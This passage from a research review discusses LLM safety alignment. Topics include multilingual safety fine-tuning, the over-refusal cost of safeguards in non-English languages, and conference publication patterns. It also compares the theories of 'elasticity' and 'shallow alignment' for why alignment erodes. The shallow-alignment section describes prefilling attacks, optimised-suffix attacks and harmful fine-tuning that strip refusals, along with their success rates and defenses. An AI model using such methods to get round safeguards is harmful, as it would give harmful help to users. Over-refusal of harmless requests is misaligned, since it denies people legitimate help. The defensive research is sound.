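The team set aside 500 prompts for testing and produced versions of them in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. GPT-4o wrote safe answers to the other 2,014 prompts, all in formal Indonesian, and the team fine-tuned Sailor2 on them. Sailor2, an 8-billion-parameter model for South-East Asian languages, had been the least safe of the ten models tested. The table shows its unsafe responses to the 500 test prompts.

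| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 | 35 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 | 29 |
| Javanese | 196 | 45 |
| Sundanese | 178 | 45 |

Unsafe responses in Javanese fell by 77%, even though none of the training data was in Javanese. Scores on six Indonesian benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point.

This seems to conflict with *The Language Barrier*, where training in a high-resource language improved safety only in high-resource languages. But Sailor2 was built for the region and supports Javanese and Sundanese, whereas Shen and colleagues used a mostly English model and languages that were rare in its training data. Javanese and Sundanese are also related to Indonesian, while Hausa isn't related to English or Chinese. IndoSafety fits the pretraining explanation quite well, since it suggests that safety training can carry over to a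 low-resource language if the model has already learned that language. Minangkabau would have been a good test because Sailor2 doesn't support it, but Azmi and colleagues left it out of the fine-tuning comparison for that reason. The two studies also differ in data and test prompts, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

The results may also overstate the improvement. The test was easy because the training and test prompts come from the same pool, and many of the local ones are variations on the same 321 examples. GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results, and may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Safety improved least on misinformation, where unsafe responses in formal Indonesian fell only from 33 to 15.

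More importantly, the team didn't test whether Sailor2 had started to refuse harmless requests. A model that refused every question about religion would do well on many of these prompts. The dataset also treats support for regional separatism as something a model should refuse, a choice open to the same objection as PKU-SafeRLHF's labels.

### What safety costs users in other languages

In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), Yoon, Park and Ritter measured how much safeguards reduce models' helpfulness on harmless questions in different languages. The questions only looked dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and were asked in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For each of four open models, they made a second version with its tendency to refuse largely removed, and GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer was more helpful. The more often the second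 version won, the higher the "safety cost". Comparing two versions of the same model largely controls for the possibility that the model may be worse at a language such as Thai.

The table shows how much higher the average cost was outside English, and also gives the rates of unsafe responses to a separate set of harmful prompts.

| Model | Extra cost outside English (points) | Unsafe responses in English | Unsafe responses in the other five languages |
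|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 | 5.4% | 3.5–8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 | 6.7% | 3.2–9.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 | 7.9% | 8.9–16.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 | 6.7% | 3.5–10.2% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the burden of safety consistently bears more heavily on users of languages other than English. Their figures show this for only two of the four models, with almost no difference for Llama and the reverse for Qwen3. They suggest that Qwen3's safeguards don't activate outside English, but this explanation isn't convincing, because Qwen3 gives unsafe responses about as rarely in most of the other languages as in English.

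For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the extra drop in the judge's preference for the version with safeguards seems real. It shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, and mostly disappeared on ordinary questions that don't look dangerous. Much of the drop didn't come from refusals, since the version with safeguards often gave less practical detail even when both versions answered. The judge still preferred the version with safeguards more often than not in every language for these two models.

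Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model that differed only in whether they received 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The English safety data apparently changed the model's behaviour most in English, which agrees with what Shen and colleagues saw two years earlier.

In these newer models, the rates of unsafe responses in English and the other languages differ by at most about 8 points, far less than in GPT-4's results. The smaller gap may not mean progress, because the two studies used different prompts and all five of the other languages have far more text available than Hausa or Igbo. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so it can't measure the difference in the leading closed models, which many people outside the English-speaking world use.

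## How do ACL venues compare with NeurIPS and ICLR for alignment methods?

Much of the best-known work on alignment methods appeared at general machine-learning conferences rather than ACL venues. The largest of these conferences is NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) is smaller and concentrates on neural networks. A team that works on language models may publish at both ACL venues and machine-learning conferences.

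### Which conferences publish more?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted papers on AI safety and AI ethics together from 2020 to 2025. They searched for 216 keywords, then used a language model to select the matching papers whose titles and abstracts were mainly about safety or ethics.

| Source | All papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the language model | Share of all papers |
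|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 5.7% |

ACL venues seem to be behind, but the three shares aren't strictly comparable. The Anthology figure includes Findings and workshops, while the NeurIPS figure leaves out 2025, a year when safety research was growing fast. The language model also filtered unevenly, rejecting 65% of the keyword matches from the Anthology and 47% from NeurIPS, but under 2% from ICLR. In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the keywords wrongly matched about half of the unrelated ones, so it seems unlikely that nearly every ICLR match was genuine. The language model also had instructions to reject papers about a dataset or survey that added nothing new to safety or ethics, which may have lowered the ACL share more than the other two.

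Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted only main-track papers, and their totals imply the opposite order. Safety and ethics papers made up about 10.9% of the papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, compared with 6.2% at NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and AAAI. The higher share doesn't show that ACL venues publish proportionally more alignment work, because the ethics papers include work on social bias, which NLP researchers study heavily. The three ACL conferences published 85 papers focused on race, compared with 30 at the other four, which accepted more than three times as many papers overall.

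The definition of safety makes an even bigger difference. Silva and Oduro limited it to highly capable systems and to dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Of the 1,882 papers they could match from those Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, they labelled only 27.3% as safety. They classed most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. Under the narrow definition, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 across the study's ten conferences, three of which specialise in ethics. A similar count for 2026 found that safety made up 8.3% of ICLR and ICML papers, but it included no ACL venue.

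Neither study has a category for alignment methods in general. Silva and Oduro found 398 papers mainly about alignment training, or 18% of their safety papers. But a paper like Self-Instruct, which isn't particularly concerned with safety, would probably be counted as general machine learning.

ACL papers also receive fewer citations on average. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 98 citations per paper at ACL, 127 at NeurIPS and 230 at ICLR for long papers on all subjects from 2014 to 2024. The medians are close, at 35 for ICLR and 32 for ACL, so a small number of very highly cited papers must account for most of ICLR's lead over ACL in the mean.

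### Do the algorithms go to one and the data to the other?

Several famous papers fit a plausible pattern in which machine-learning conferences publish the training algorithms and ACL venues publish the data and evaluations. InstructGPT, which made RLHF the standard way to train an assistant, appeared at NeurIPS, as did DPO. Safe RLHF, which trains separate models for reward and harm, appeared at ICLR. ACL published Self-Instruct, PKU-SafeRLHF and the TruthfulQA benchmark.

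Other papers don't fit the pattern of datasets at ACL venues and methods at NeurIPS and ICLR. FLAN, one of the first instruction-tuned models, appeared at ICLR, although its main novelty was its data. Google researchers rewrote about 60 existing NLP datasets as instructions, then trained the model on them in the ordinary way. BeaverTails, a safety preference dataset with the same first author as PKU-SafeRLHF, appeared at NeurIPS. Conversely, ACL 2026 published Pref-CTRL, a method for aligning models with preferences.

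A handful of well-known papers is poor evidence for or against this division, and neither of the two counts above tests it. Silva and Oduro came closest by recording whether each safety or ethics paper offered a training method, a benchmark, an attack or something else, but they did not report the results separately for each conference. The division is plausible as a loose tendency, but it has prominent exceptions.

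### Elasticity: the model as a data compressor

Two prize-winning papers from 2025 allow a closer comparison, because both try to explain why safety alignment is so easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2025) won a best paper award at ACL after an earlier version appeared at a NeurIPS workshop. Ji also led the work on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Their theory relies on the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, an efficient code can store that token in one bit, while a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict a dataset better is therefore the same as training it to compress that dataset into fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so when it learns from several datasets, the largest one influences it most.

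The theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for the pretraining data, D₂ is much smaller and stands for the alignment data, and D₃ is a still smaller set of new data. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Adding new data changes the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment used 100 million, so that k is 10,000. If new data shifts γ₁ by 0.00001, it should shift γ₂ by about 0.1, times the constant. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, which stretches the weak spring a long way and the stiff one hardly at all. They call the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour "elasticity".

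The constant could matter a lot. In the proof, it depends on a parameter, α, that describes how probability is spread over possible responses. The effect on the alignment data is k/α² times the effect on the pretraining data, and the proof assumes that α is large. If α is 10, the factor of 10,000 in the example shrinks to 100.

The other assumptions are strong too. The theorem treats each dataset as a tree of possible responses and assumes the model learns only the top levels. It also requires the datasets to be independent and the probabilities in each to follow a Pareto distribution (a few very common responses and a long tail of rare ones) with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues name this as the theory's main limitation. A more serious gap may be that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets mixed together, whereas real fine-tuning comes later and uses only the new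 data.

The direction of the change is also unclear in the 2024 preprint. Its formula for γ subtracts the compressed length from a constant, so a rise in γ should mean better compression, but the preprint describes it as worse. The ratio between the two changes is the same either way, but the claim that new data damages alignment depends on the direction, so the experiments have to support it.

The first experiment tested "resistance", the idea that a model moves towards its pretraining behaviour more easily than away from it. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model and saved three versions along the way. Training a later version on an earlier version's responses gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were large (0.167 against 0.235) and some tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The result is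 consistent with resistance, but it could also arise because later versions have had more training or because earlier versions' responses are easier to predict.

The second experiment tested "rebound", the idea that more alignment makes the return faster. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, but they declined faster and ended up worse. The faster decline is unsurprising given their higher starting point, but that doesn't explain why they ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the model had come close to its pretraining behaviour.

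Among the model sizes tested (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters), rebound was stronger in larger models. It was also stronger in models with more pretraining, and it still appeared when the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews before positive ones. Elasticity therefore seems to be a property of fine-tuning in general, which affects safety because developers usually add it by fine-tuning.

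### Shallow alignment: the first words of a response

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trace the weakness in safety alignment to the start of the model's response. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2025.

The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose a pretrained model begins to comply with a dangerous request half the time and, once it has begun, continues 90% of the time. Then 45% of its responses are harmful. Safety training could reduce this to 0.09% just by cutting the chance of a compliant opening to 0.1%. The model would do well in ordinary tests, but it would still continue 90% of the time whenever something made it begin to comply.

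Qi and colleagues found that real models come fairly close to this. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, and 68.6% of its responses were harmful. When they made every response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, without any safety training. They also found that, on harmful answers, the predictions of pretrained models and their aligned versions differed far more over the first few tokens than later. The aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer on its own, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when they supplied the first five tokens of one, and in 57.0% when they supplied the first forty.

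Ordinary training does little to teach a model safe behaviour beyond the opening of a response. People who write example responses don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. RLHF scores only what the model itself writes, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening that could be penalised. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that a pretrained model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal once one has begun, so training on those later words teaches it very little.

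Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning removes safety so quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most.

Their main remedy is a new kind of training example, in which the response starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. They made these from 256 harmful instructions and mixed them with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. After this training, attacks that started the model's response with five harmful tokens succeeded in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. The success rate of an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on a standard test set. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in helpfulness comparisons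 fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

A penalty on changes to the first five tokens of a model's responses can limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples with the penalty, 4.6% of responses were harmful, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty had little effect on performance in most useful tasks, although Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. It protects a model only when the company that provides it also controls the fine-tuning, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the penalty out.

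These two papers also don't fit the supposed division between conferences. The ACL paper offers a theory of training, and the ICLR paper's main remedy is a small dataset.

### Do the two explanations compete?

Elasticity and shallow alignment mostly don't conflict, because elasticity concerns how much data shaped a behaviour and shallow alignment concerns where in a response the behaviour sits. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites both, shallow alignment as a mechanism and elasticity as a theory. Elasticity can't explain why a harmful opening to a response gets past a model's alignment, since that involves no further training, and shallow alignment doesn't obviously explain the rebound with film reviews, which have no standard refusal at the start.

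Ji and colleagues and Qi and colleagues mean different things by "deeper" alignment, so their results on whether it lasts longer can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Ji and colleagues found that models trained on more alignment data lost their alignment faster. Qi and colleagues found that a model whose alignment extended to later tokens kept its safety better when they fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. An experiment that varied the amount of data and the token depth separately would show how the two interact.

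Later work on elasticity supports the finding that further training reverses alignment more than it supports the original explanation. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also observed this reversal. In their theory, its strength depends on how aligned the model currently is and how narrow its range of responses has become. The theory predicts that less varied training data should produce a stronger rebound, and their experiments supported this. They also found that a model that had lost its alignment relearned it faster than it had first learned it. A simple return to pretraining behaviour can't explain this, because the earlier alignment must have left some effect on the model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples trigger much more reversion than others, particularly those that differ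 most from what the aligned model would have written, so the amount of data only partly explains reversion.

Tests suggest that better training can reduce shallow alignment. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the order of the training data made three models suppress unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did, even at positions 20 to 100 of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model still detects harm internally while writing a harmful answer. The signal is faint in the words of the answer but becomes clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model apparently still detects the harm late in a response, but has learned to act on it mainly at the beginning.

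It isn't clear how general shallow alignment is. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but is not enough to show that safety training changes only the style of responses. Qi and colleagues' evidence comes from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Gemma models, which are much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026.
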